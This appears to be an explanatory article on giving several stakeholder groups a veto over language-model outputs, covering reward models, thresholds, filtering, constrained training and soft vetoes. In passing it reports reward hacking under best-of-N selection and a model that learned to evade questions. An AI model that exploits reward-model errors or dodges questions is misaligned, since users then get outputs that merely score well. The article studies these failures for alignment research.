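# Unanimity and veto rules when aligning AI to multiple stakeholder groups

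## What is a unanimity rule for AI outputs?

A unanimity rule for AI outputs allows an AI system to give an answer only if each of several groups of people finds it acceptable. Each group therefore has a veto, meaning it can exclude an answer whatever the other groups want. If the groups veto every candidate answer, the system uses a fallback that its developer chose beforehand, such as a refusal. Most of these concepts come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. They are relevant to language models because ordinary training gives a model one standard of a good answer for all users, and people who disagree about politics, religion or family life don't share a single standard.

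### How preference training settles disagreement

A language model learns first to continue text and then, from examples, to answer questions. Developers next adjust it with people's judgements, usually by a method that goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out its standard form. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. From many such comparisons the developer fits a reward model, a function r that gives each response y to a prompt x a single number. The fit usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers y to another response z depends only on the gap between their scores:

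P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, z)]))

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means that y wins about 88 per cent of the time. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly, less a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the reference model, which is the same model as it was before preference training. In the ideal case the trained model ends up giving each response with a probability proportional to

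(its probability under the reference model) × exp(β · r(x, y))

where a larger β means a looser tie to the reference model.

This scheme depends heavily on the reward model. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a post from OpenAI, calls reward models the "predominant mechanism" of the method. The standard scheme uses one reward model for everybody.

Suppose a user asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Three groups have a stake in the answer: Large (60 per cent of the population), Middle (25 per cent) and Small (15 per cent). Answer A says flatly that it would help. Answer B agrees with less confidence and treats lost incentives to work as a serious objection. Everybody in Large and Middle prefers A, and everybody in Small prefers B. Annotators drawn at random from this population will choose A in 85 per cent of comparisons, and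 the reward model that best fits those choices gives A a lead of about 1.73, the natural logarithm of 85/15. A would get the same lead if there were no groups and each person chose A 85 times in 100, so the score doesn't show whether one group consistently disagrees or everyone is somewhat unsure. Training can then widen the gap. If the reference model was equally likely to give either answer, the trained model chooses A over B 85 per cent of the time when β is 1 and more than 99 per cent when β is 3.

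Small lost because of an assumption in the statistics, not because anyone decided it should. Halpern and colleagues describe the assumption as treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, called the result a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation". *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) makes the same point more mildly, stating that where annotators disagree, the reward model "is performing an act of aggregation". Under ideal conditions, the fitted scores rank responses as the hidden rule's known equivalent, the Borda count, would. The Borda count is a voting method that awards points by rank.

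The three groups and their preferences are invented, but the prompt is real. It comes from *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which asked about 1,000 people from 19 countries what they wanted from answers to contested questions. On the whole, participants rated a one-sided stance on basic income as something to avoid, but they disagreed about what the answer should do instead. One criterion was to present both sides so that users could reach their own conclusion, and another was to present both sides so that the model could reach its own. On a prompt about polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it and another was to include Islamic context, so no answer can meet both. To produce a usable standard, the researchers kept up to four highly rated and compatible criteria per prompt, and they warn that the shortened list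 often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants. Selecting criteria this way is also a form of aggregation, though readers can at least inspect it.

It is harder to say how much is lost by choosing a single winner. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides some early evidence from Malaysia. Participants marked each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, instead of choosing a favourite. On 85 of 107 prompts (79 per cent), a majority accepted at least two answers, so a method that keeps only the top one would have discarded at least one of them. For example, the date of Malaysia's independence is 1957 if one means the Federation of Malaya and 1963 if one means the formation of Malaysia. The study had only 20 participants, and a "majority" was two judges out of three, so the exact percentage is not very reliable. The change of question matters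 more than the figure, because people who would have disagreed about the best answer agreed that more than one was acceptable.

### The rule and its thresholds

A unanimity rule builds on that second question and keeps the groups apart. The developer fits a separate reward model r_g for each group g and sets an acceptance threshold t_g, the lowest score at which the group counts an output as acceptable. From a menu of candidate outputs, the system may give response y to prompt x only if

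r_g(x, y) ≥ t_g for every group g.

If no candidate meets the condition, the system uses the fallback.

Training separate reward models for different groups is feasible. Sodhi and colleagues studied two, one from a general population similar to ChatGPT's users and one from experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The general users' model rewarded confident, concrete answers, even when they contained minor inaccuracies, and tended to give overly cautious answers lower scores. The experts' model penalised invented specifics and favoured short refusals. Part of this difference arose because the two populations saw different prompts. Still, a bold guess could easily score well on the first model and badly on the second.

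The basic-income question has two more candidates, C and R. C sets out the evidence on both sides and draws no conclusion. R is a short refusal that also serves as the fallback. Every group's threshold is 4.

| Answer | Large (60%) | Middle (25%) | Small (15%) | Under the unanimity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a basic income would help | 10 | 7 | 1 | Small vetoes it |
| B: it would probably help, but lost work incentives are a serious worry | 9 | 6 | 5 | passes |
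| C: evidence on both sides, no conclusion | 6 | 6 | 6 | passes |
| R: a short refusal (the fallback) | 4 | 4 | 4 | passes |

Small's score of 1 removes A, and would do so even if Large scored A at 1,000. In this example, each group's threshold equals its score for the fallback, so "acceptable" means "no worse than a refusal". The definition doesn't require this, and a group might well set its threshold above or below its score for a refusal.

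The rule needs only a yes or a no from each group, so the developer does not have to add up scores across groups. Adding scores only makes sense if a point means the same thing to everyone, and Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) point out in *Policy Aggregation* that observed choices cannot establish that. Doubling all of one person's rewards leaves that person's best course of action unchanged, but it can change which option has the highest total. In the table, A has the highest population-weighted average score, 7.9 against 7.65 for B. Doubling Small's scores puts B ahead, 8.4 to 8.05. The unanimity rule gives the same result in both cases, provided that Small's threshold doubles too, because it compares scores only within each group.

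I would be too quick, however, to conclude that the groups' standards no longer need comparing at all.

The rule still compares the groups, but through their thresholds. Suppose Middle is harder to please and sets its threshold at 6.5. Middle now rejects B, C and R, Small still rejects A, and nothing passes. The system then gives the refusal, which Middle also finds unacceptable. A more demanding group has more power to block outputs, but yes-or-no answers don't show whether it has more at stake.

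Thresholds also need an anchor. Bradley–Terry scores are fixed only up to a constant: add 5 to every score on a prompt and the model predicts exactly the same choices, so "at least 4" means nothing by itself. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, trace this to the data, since a comparison shows which response is better and leaves open whether either is any good. Their remedy is to let annotators reject all the responses on offer. They set the score of that outside option to zero, and a response's score becomes

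r(x, y) = log P(annotator chooses y) − log P(annotator rejects everything).

A positive score then means the output is acceptable. The standard for acceptability can and should vary by prompt, because people forgive a small mistake more readily in a poem than in a factual answer.

It takes less work to calibrate an existing reward model against judgements of the responses it scores. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) did this for a harmlessness model with scores between −36 and 0, and over 90 per cent of responses scoring −12 or above counted as harmless. That threshold is useful, but up to one in ten of the responses that meet it could still be harmful. The result also covers only one model and one idea of harm, so a developer who wants a veto for each group has to repeat the calibration for each.

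A unanimity rule produces a set of permitted answers, which may be empty. If the set contains more than one answer, a second rule has to choose among them. In the example, the set is B, C and R. Choosing the answer with the highest population-weighted average score gives B, and choosing the answer whose lowest group score is highest gives C. A system that always refused would also comply with the unanimity rule. Because the vetoes only exclude answers, much of what users experience depends on the second rule.

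### What the rule is easily confused with

The word "unanimity" has another meaning in this literature. Halpern and colleagues use it for the Pareto axiom, which says that if everyone prefers y to z, then y must rank above z, and a system that could give y must not choose z. The axiom compares two answers, whereas the unanimity rule checks a single answer against each group's threshold. In the table, every group prefers B to R, so the Pareto axiom excludes R, although the unanimity rule permits it. The axiom permits A, because Large prefers it to every other answer, but the unanimity rule excludes it. Standard training can violate even the Pareto axiom. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that a reward model restricted to a weighted sum of fixed features of the text can score z above y even when every annotator prefers y, because the same few weights must serve all comparisons.

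Consensus through discussion differs from a unanimity rule. In a discussion, people may change their minds or write a new answer that was on nobody's list, whereas the rule takes their preferences and the list of possible answers as fixed. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) regard the two as complementary, with a formal rule used if people still disagree after discussion.

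The unanimity rule gives all the groups the same veto power, unlike a rule that gives a veto only to one designated party, such as a regulator or the developer's own safety team. If only Large held a veto, A would pass and Small could not block it.

It also matters whether a group can veto single outputs or only a whole policy, meaning everything a system does across all situations. Alamdari and colleagues let people judge a whole policy by its average value to them. Imagine a model that gives A on a tenth of such questions and C on the rest. Small's average score is 5.5, well above 4, so Small would accept the model. A veto over single outputs would still remove A every time. It is therefore much stricter, and it rules out bargains in which a group tolerates an answer it dislikes on one topic in return for something it wants on another.

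An answer that everyone accepts may represent hardly anyone's view. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish finding one broadly acceptable response from covering the range of opinions people hold and from reproducing how common each opinion is. Answer C happens to cover both sides, but R also passes the unanimity test without covering either.

### Why a threshold rule?

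Dong and colleagues prove that only one family of rules for sorting answers into permitted and forbidden, the threshold rules, satisfies a set of four conditions. In their model, each voter has a score for every option and a personal threshold, and a rule returns the set of options that society consents to. A threshold rule with parameter α permits every option that at least a share α of the voters accept. It permits everything at α = 0 and is the unanimity rule at α = 1. They also include a limiting case, α = ∞, which rejects every option. Unanimity is therefore the strictest threshold rule that can permit any option.

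Four conditions together imply a threshold rule, which permits an answer if at least a fixed number of voters accept it. Independence of other candidates requires the verdict on an answer to depend only on which voters accept it, not on what they think of other answers. Anonymity requires the verdict to stay the same when voters swap identities, so only the number who accept the answer matters. Approval monotonicity requires a permitted answer to stay permitted when one more voter accepts it, so there must be a lowest number of acceptances that suffices. Equality requires the same verdict for two answers whenever each voter scores them the same, so that number is the same for all answers.

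Each condition excludes something that a developer might want. A rule that permits whichever answers have the most acceptances breaks independence, because an answer can stop being permitted when another gains support. Giving a veto to Small alone breaks anonymity. A rule that permitted only answers accepted by exactly two of three groups, perhaps to encourage debate, would break monotonicity. Real systems routinely break equality, because a developer's standing ban on an answer, whatever people think of it, treats that answer differently from others with the same scores. Developers have to apply such bans outside the unanimity rule, by removing the banned answers before the groups vote.

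Arrow's impossibility theorem, published in 1951, shows that a method for combining people's rankings into one social ranking cannot meet a few mild conditions, including a form of independence, unless one person dictates the result. Summarizing later research, Conitzer and colleagues say that rules based on rankings must weaken independence to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoers. Threshold rules avoid this tradeoff because they use information that rankings lack, namely where each voter draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable. With three groups and α = 2/3, the rule satisfies independence and no single group can block anything. The vetoes at α = 1 result from choosing that threshold, and Arrow's theorem gives no reason to prefer it to any other.

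Independence is the most important condition and the most open to doubt. Because of it, the rule accepts R even though every group prefers both B and C. The rule also counts how many groups object to an output but ignores what share of the alternatives they prefer to it. Dong and colleagues go on to study rules without independence, including a version of the proportional veto core, in which a coalition's power to block grows with its size.

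The result also depends on who the voters are. In the theorem they are individuals. If the people in each group think alike, 85 per cent of individuals accept A, and it passes at any α up to 0.85. If the groups are the voters, anonymity gives Small the same weight as Large, and two of the three voters accept A. At α = 1 this difference in weight doesn't matter, because a single refusal blocks an output however many people it represents. But unanimity among groups is still far weaker than unanimity among people, because a member of Large who cannot stand B has no veto. Large's reward model merges that objection with the judgements of everyone else in the group, just as a single reward model merged Small's objection with everyone else's judgements.

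## How is a group veto built into a language model?

### Filtering

The most direct way is to leave the language model unchanged and filter its responses. For each prompt, the system samples N candidate responses, scores each one with every group's reward model and applies the unanimity rule to the candidates. On the basic-income question, no user sees A as long as Small's reward model scores it correctly.

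A filter is also easy to change, because the developer can raise a threshold or add a fourth group without retraining the language model. But every reply requires N candidate responses and a full set of scores, and the model still has to write at least one candidate that passes.

### When the reward models are wrong

A filter relies on reward models to estimate each group's vetoes, and those estimates can be wrong. Suppose each of ten groups has a reward model that wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the outputs the group would accept. If the errors are independent, an output that everybody would accept passes all ten checks with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The probability is 95 per cent if all ten models wrongly reject the same outputs, and 50 per cent if no two models wrongly reject the same output. Reward models that share a base model and much of their training data probably share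 many of their errors, so the true figure may be a little higher than 60 per cent.

Wrong acceptances, by contrast, are most likely when only one group objects, which is the case a veto is meant for. Suppose each of the three models also accepts 5 per cent of the outputs its group would reject. An output that all three groups would reject gets through only if all three models fail, which happens about once in 8,000 times. An answer like A, which only Small would reject, gets through if Small's model fails and the other two correctly accept it, which happens 4.5 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05).

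The share of mistakes among the outputs that pass also depends on how rare good outputs are. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models to do mathematics, derives the relation from Bayes' theorem. If a share a of candidates is truly acceptable, and the check passes all of those plus a share e of the others, then the share of mistakes among the passing outputs is

(1 − a)e / (a + (1 − a)e).

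Suppose the reward models pass every acceptable output but also wrongly pass 5 per cent of unacceptable ones. If half the candidates are acceptable, about 5 per cent of the outputs that pass are mistakes. If only one candidate in a hundred is acceptable, that share rises to about 83 per cent. Acceptable outputs are rarer when groups disagree sharply, so the same reward models let through a larger share of mistakes on the most contested prompts.

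Sampling more answers doesn't fix this. According to *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), if a system keeps sampling until its checker accepts something, the chance that the accepted answer is correct converges to the checker's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Running the check several times and taking a majority vote doesn't always help either. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out that repeated checks of one candidate are not independent, and that voting makes matters worse if the checker accepts most wrong answers most of the time. For instance, if a language model judge accepts a certain bad answer on 60 per cent of tries, a majority of eleven tries accepts it about 75 per cent of the time.

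Better data for each group would help, but it is harder to get when there are more groups. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that very fine groups leave little data for each reward model, while coarse groups hide disagreement among their members. A developer who splits Small in two to represent it better adds a veto and makes both of the new reward models noisier.

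All of these error rates hold only if the candidates are typical of what the reward models saw in training. Hard selection breaks that condition, because the candidate with the highest estimated score is often one whose score the model has overestimated. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the effect on accuracy with best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. With a small Llama model and a reward model called OASST, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent at N = 512. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point after which more selection distorts the model's output without increasing true reward. The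 same paper also lists cases in which true quality keeps rising, or dips first and then improves.

A threshold exploits errors in the reward models less than best-of-N does, since a score of 5 passes as surely as a score of 9. This advantage shrinks if the second rule picks the survivor with the highest average score from the same models. Yu and colleagues reduce the problem by lowering the score of unusual answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and subtract a penalty where the prediction is poor. Accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 rose from 71.5 to 81.1 per cent. On the harder tasks it rose from 1.7 to 11 per cent, and choosing by the penalty alone reached 22.1 per cent. For a veto, the developer could require the lowered score to reach each group's threshold. That would block more bad outputs but also more good ones, especially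 with ten groups, since any one of them can reject an output.

### Constrained training

Filtering adds a cost to every reply. The alternative is to train the model so that it seldom writes answers a group would veto. In constrained training, the developer picks one objective r₀, such as the population-weighted average score, and adds a minimum for each group:

maximise E[r₀(x, y)] − (penalty for moving away from the reference model)

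subject to E[r_g(x, y)] ≥ t_g for every group g.

Here E is the average over prompts and over the responses that the model gives to them. The usual way to solve such a problem is to attach a Lagrange multiplier to each constraint, a number λ_g that is never negative. The model trains on the combined score r₀ + Σ λ_g r_g, and after each round the algorithm updates the multipliers:

λ_g ← max(0, λ_g + step size × (t_g − E[r_g])).

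A group's multiplier rises while its average reward is below the group's minimum and falls while the average is above it. For any given multipliers, the method is ordinary preference training with a weighted sum of the groups' rewards as the reward, and the minimums affect training only by setting the weights.

This version of the running example uses the population-weighted average as r₀ and ignores the penalty for leaving the reference model. With all multipliers at zero, the model always gives A, which scores 7.9 against 7.65 for B. Small's average is then 1, which is 3 below its threshold, so Small's multiplier rises. Once the multiplier passes 0.0625, B has the higher combined score and the model switches to B. Small's average becomes 5, which is 1 above the threshold, so the multiplier falls until the model switches back to A. Each round of A raises the multiplier three times as much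 as a round of B lowers it, so the model spends about a quarter of its rounds on A. Averaged over training, Small gets exactly 4. But the developer deploys the model from the last round, which always gives A or always gives B.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, show that if an algorithm adjusts the model and the multipliers together in small steps, the two can circle the solution or spiral away from it, even in very simple problems. Their method predicts the next step and corrects for it, in practice by replacing the multiplier's latest gradient with twice that gradient minus the previous one. They prove that the final model converges to the optimum if the algorithm can set the output probabilities freely, and to a neighbourhood of the optimum if it has to work through a neural network's parameters.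 In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model with about 27,000 training prompts, their method ended with better helpfulness and safety scores than the standard one. They deliberately chose large step sizes that destabilise the standard method, so the test shows robustness to bad settings more than a gain over a well-tuned baseline.

A second difficulty is that the algorithm sees only estimated rewards. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, work out how far the resulting model can fall short. Their model maximises the reward of a target population subject to a minimum expected reward for a protected group, with both rewards estimated from a fixed set of comparisons. With high probability, the protected group's true average falls below its minimum by at most

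ε + LR/(T + 1).

The first term, ε, bounds the error in the group's estimated rewards, and under good conditions it shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. The second term comes from stopping the algorithm after T updates. In that term, R is the upper limit on the multiplier, and L measures how fast the group's average changes with the multiplier. More computing removes the second term but not the first. A cautious version of the algorithm raises the minimum by ε before it starts, so the model it returns meets the true minimum with high probability. If the algorithm can't find a model that meets the raised minimum, it stops and reports that.

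These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. Rewards must be linear in features the developer already knows, and the algorithm must compute averages exactly, which is realistic for a short list of candidates but much less so for free text. With several protected groups, the bounds on each group's shortfall still hold but the convergence rates do not, and the standard theory requires that some model give every group strictly more than its minimum. Latham and Moharrami also face the anchoring problem from the first section, because adding a constant to a group's scores changes its average. They suggest requiring a gain over the reference model instead. This cancels the constant, but it guarantees the group an improvement rather than a minimum average score.

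The experiment used the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, with about 74,000 training comparisons and 7,000 test comparisons. The model chose between two stored responses to each prompt, maximising safety subject to a minimum helpfulness score. That minimum was 70 per cent of the way from the reference model's score to the best score available. The reference model fell short of it by 0.239. The trained model fell short by 0.0006 on the training data and met the minimum on the test data. The two reward models scored helpfulness and safety, not the preferences of two groups of people, and the step sizes came from a heuristic that the theorems do not cover.

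*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) also allows for estimation error, by applying the minimum to a pessimistic estimate of each secondary objective. In a test on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, training on helpfulness alone produced scores of 0.76 for helpfulness, −0.42 for humour and −0.23 for harmlessness. The paper's method produced 0.39, 0.22 and 0.17, though a rival method did better on harmlessness, with 0.23. Because good thresholds are hard to know in advance, the algorithm periodically resets each minimum to a fraction of what a recent version of the model achieved. A group whose scores start low would then get a low minimum, regardless of what it considers acceptable.

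### Why an average is not a veto

Each of these constraints limits an average, so at best it gives a group the weaker veto from the first section, which applies to a whole policy and not to single outputs. A model that gives A in 40 per cent of its replies to the basic-income question and C in the other 60 per cent passes, because Small's average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 6 = 4. If B is also an option, the constrained model with the highest population-weighted average still gives A a quarter of the time and B the rest, because B gives Small more than the average it requires, which leaves room for some A replies.

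Li and colleagues test their algorithm on a toy problem with the same feature. One of its two answers scores −0.7 on the constraint and the other scores 0.3, and any score below zero is a violation. Their algorithm correctly converges to the optimal solution, which gives the violating answer 30 per cent of the time.

Averaging over prompts loosens the constraint further. If one prompt in a hundred concerns basic income and the model gives Small a 6 on everything else, it can answer A to every basic income prompt and leave Small's overall average at 5.95. Latham and Moharrami state that their guarantee does not hold per prompt or per response. Adding statistical confidence doesn't solve this problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) starts from Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits the expected harmfulness of responses, and guarantees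 with high probability that the limit holds, but the limit still applies to an average. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises multiplier methods on similar grounds and proposes a fixed penalty instead.

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, found that a stricter average constraint and a larger fixed penalty both improved the typical case but left the large violations in place, apparently because the model satisfied the constraint by a wide margin on easy inputs and kept failing on hard ones. They replaced the single multiplier with a separate one for each training example, so that a good result on one prompt can't offset a bad result on another. In a task that ranks search passages, the average violation over the worst 5 per cent of test cases was 120 with an average constraint, 105 with a fixed penalty and 2.4 with a constraint on every example. In a safety task,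 the figures were 0.31, 0.32 and 0.09 respectively.

In the safety task, the stricter method required a high probability of refusal on each unsafe prompt and a low one on each safe prompt. The model refused every unsafe prompt in one test set, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5 per cent. With average constraints, the win rate fell by 9 per cent at the same refusal rate. The experiments used models with fewer than 7 billion parameters.

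Constraints on every example can be impossible to meet together, so Hounie and colleagues also let the algorithm relax individual constraints in exchange for a penalty. On a second test set, a classifier judged 96 per cent of responses harmless without relaxation, and 77 or 60 per cent as the penalty was lowered. If the constraints are a group's vetoes, a low penalty lets the model override the group on the prompts where obeying the veto would most reduce performance on the main training objective. Even without relaxation, this training lowers the probability of a bad output on each prompt but doesn't bring it to zero. The first section's formula for the ideal trained model has the same limit, because a finite score can't turn a positive probability into zero. A developer who needs A never to appear still has to filter, though constrained training can help by raising the share of candidates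 that pass.

### The soft veto

Constrained training compares each group's average score with that group's threshold. Another approach changes the score of each output so that one group's strong approval can't offset another's objection. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) derived such a score from probabilities in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They wanted outputs that were both helpful and harmless, but the derivation works equally well if groups replace those two properties.

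Start with a reference output for each prompt, such as the refusal R, and say that a group judges y to be good if it prefers y to the reference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that judgement is σ(r_g(x, y) − r_g(x, R)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Any constant added to the group's scores cancels, so the reference output does the work of a threshold. Now suppose the developer wants the model to write as the reference model would if it gave only outputs that every group judges good. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each output should be proportional to

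(its probability under the reference model) × P(all groups judge y good).

Preference training with a score u produces (probability under the reference model) × exp(β · u). With β = 1 the two match if u is the logarithm of P(all groups judge y good), and a larger β raises that probability to the power β. If the groups' judgements are independent once the prompt and the output are given, the joint probability is a product and its logarithm is a sum:

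u(x, y) = Σ log σ(r_g(x, y) − r_g(x, R)).

The table applies this to the running example. The last column assumes that β is 1 and that the reference model was equally likely to give any of the four answers.

| Answer | Large | Middle | Small | All three judge it good | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.998 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 3% |
| B | 0.993 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.640 | 43% |
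| C | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.683 | 46% |
| R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 8% |

A ranks below the refusal, and Large can't change that by scoring A higher. Even if Large scored A at 1,000, its 0.998 would rise only to 1 and the product would still round to 0.045. But the veto is soft, because A still appears in 3 per cent of replies at β = 1 and in about one in 6,000 at β = 3.

Whether the independence assumption is reasonable depends on what "the group judges y good" means. It could mean that one person drawn at random from the group prefers y to the reference. If the developer draws one person from each group separately, the judgements are independent by construction, and the score is the chance that all three people approve. This is a sensible quantity, but it is not the unanimity rule. If instead each group has a settled verdict and the probabilities express the developer's uncertainty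 about it, independence is doubtful, because reward models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes.

Reward models give only each group's separate probability of approving, which limits the probability that all of them approve to a range. For A, the chance that all three groups approve can't exceed 0.047, Small's own probability, however the groups' approvals are related. For B it lies between 0.605 and 0.731, and for C between 0.642 and 0.881. Under the soft veto, A therefore still scores far below B and C if the approvals aren't independent, but the slight preference for C over B might not hold. The range widens quickly with more groups. Ten groups that each approve with probability 0.9 all approve 35 per cent of the time if they are independent and 90 per cent if they always agree.

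This dependence also makes the result sensitive to how the developer draws the groups. If Small is split into two halves with identical preferences, its objection enters the sum twice. A's product drops from 0.045 to 0.002, C's share of replies rises from 46 to 53 per cent, and B's falls from 43 to 41 per cent. The result under a hard veto wouldn't change, because a second identical veto excludes nothing new.

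Wang and colleagues compared their score with weighted sums of the raw rewards, which can be the same for a balanced output and a lopsided one. An output that beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both properties has the same raw total as one with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99, but the soft veto makes the balanced output about 1.8 times as likely. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using weights from 0.1 to 0.9 for the weighted sum. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the untrained model's median on both properties. The soft veto produced more wins, both in ordinary training and when the system only picked the best of up to 191 samples. It also did better when the model had changed little from its starting point, where reward hacking should be minor, which suggests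 that combining the rewards this way helps in itself. The gap became much larger under heavy optimisation, because the soft veto stops rewarding further gains on a property where an output already scores well. Both properties were rated by a general pool of annotators, so the experiment does not test groups with opposing values.

### Steep penalties and power means

The log-sigmoid curve is one way to punish low scores and discount high ones. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, took another from economics, where a common assumption is that the first loaf of bread matters far more than the hundredth. In the version they settled on, a score r with threshold t becomes

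log(r − t + 1) if r is above t, and 2 × (r − t) if it is not.

If the developer applies this formula to all three groups and adds the results, A gets −2.7, B 3.6, C 3.3 and R, the refusal, 0. A ranks below R because the formula doubles Small's shortfall of 3. Without the doubling, A would score 0.3 and beat R. The formula is a weaker veto than the log-sigmoid score because the logarithm grows slowly but without limit. If Large scored A at about 3,700, A would overtake B.

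Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and transformed only the harmlessness reward. Excluding ties, a larger Gemma model rated the new model's answers better than those of a model trained on the plain sum in 75 per cent of comparisons for harmlessness and 52 per cent for helpfulness. Removing the doubled penalty but keeping the logarithm sharply reduced helpfulness because the model began to evade questions. Removing the logarithm but keeping the penalty barely changed the results, so most of the benefit seems to come from the steep part of the curve. A threshold of zero for every prompt worked best, although the zero point of Bradley–Terry scores is arbitrary. Wang and colleagues found that their method performed worse with a constant zero reference than the raw reward did.

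The power mean gives the developer a single setting for how much low scores count. For positive scores and group weights w_g that add up to 1, it is

(Σ w_g · r_g^p)^(1/p), with p no greater than 1.

At p = 1 this is the weighted average, and as p falls the lowest scores matter more. With population weights, A scores 7.9 at p = 1 but only 4.1 at p = −1, while B goes from 7.65 to 7.2. In the limit as p goes to minus infinity, only the lowest score counts: 1 for A, 5 for B and 6 for C. The worst-off-group rule maximises this lowest score. The unanimity rule compares it with a threshold, which works if all groups share the same threshold or the developer first shifts their scores so that they do.

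In *Projection Optimization*, Xiong and Singh (2025) use power means to define what satisfies a group. The groups agree on how helpful or harmless a response is but differ in how much they care about each quality. Each group has its own weights, exponent p and minimum value, which together determine its target set, the combinations of average rewards that would satisfy it. Xiong and Singh define consensus as the overlap of all the target sets. Their algorithm repeatedly trains on a weighted sum of the objectives, measures the resulting average rewards, and chooses the next round's weights to move those rewards towards the overlap. They prove that the remaining distance to the overlap approaches the smallest achievable distance as data and rounds increase.

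The reported tests with Llama-2-7B measure the distance to a single target set with p = 0.5. For helpfulness and harmlessness with equal weights, the distance was 0.015, compared with 0.078 and 0.103 for two methods based on weighted sums. For harmlessness and humour, the method mostly beat the better of those two by a small margin, and it did slightly worse with one choice of weights.

This consensus resembles a unanimity rule, but it again concerns average rewards, so it permits individual outputs that a group would reject. When a filter finds no acceptable candidate, it returns the fallback. If no model can reach the overlap, Xiong and Singh's algorithm instead returns one that comes as close as possible, which leaves at least one group unsatisfied.

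## How often can every group be satisfied?

A rule that gives every group a veto is useful only if some output survives all the vetoes. Suppose each group accepts a randomly chosen output with probability p, independently of the other groups. All k groups then accept it with probability p^k, and a menu of N independent candidates contains at least one that passes with probability

1 − (1 − p^k)^N.

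| Groups | p = 0.8: a single output passes | p = 0.8: at least one of 16 passes | p = 0.9: a single output passes | p = 0.9: at least one of 16 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.51 | over 0.99 | 0.73 | over 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.35 | over 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.87 |

At p = 0.8, at least one of 16 candidates usually passes with ten groups, but usually none does with twenty. Generating more candidates helps, but each additional group raises the number needed by about a quarter. For a 95 per cent chance that at least one passes, the system needs 27 candidates with ten groups and 259 with twenty. These figures exclude the fallback refusal because it always passes in the basic-income example, and the relevant measure is how often another candidate passes.

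Real groups share many standards, such as a dislike of insults and invented facts, so they agree more often than independent groups would. Suppose ten groups all accept the same half of outputs, and each independently accepts any other output with probability 0.6. Each group still accepts 80 per cent of outputs overall, but all ten accept a random output about 50 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent if their judgements were fully independent.

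Extra candidates may not help much, though. A menu of 16 almost always contains an uncontroversial output if such outputs are spread across all prompts. But if they are all answers to uncontroversial prompts, a menu of 16 on a contested prompt contains a passing output only 9 per cent of the time. The average over all prompts is then 55 per cent, well below the 84 per cent for independent groups. Real use is probably closer to this second case, since hardly anyone objects to requests such as help with a spreadsheet.

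Fewer outputs satisfy every group when the groups reject different outputs than when their rejections are independent. If five groups each reject a different fifth of all outputs, no output satisfies all five, even though each group accepts 80 per cent. If their rejections were independent, about a third of outputs would satisfy all five. Even two groups can rule out every answer if one rejects all answers that take a side and the other rejects all answers that don't.

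### Evidence from CoVal

The most direct evidence comes from CoVal (OpenAI, January 2026), the dataset that supplied the basic-income prompt. Its roughly 1,000 participants ranked four responses to each prompt and could flag any of them as unacceptable. Three of the responses expressed different realistic opinions on how best to answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth, according to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), an earlier report on the same data collection. Dong and colleagues treated each flag as a veto and found that 175 of the 319 cases they analysed (55 per cent) had a response that nobody rejected.

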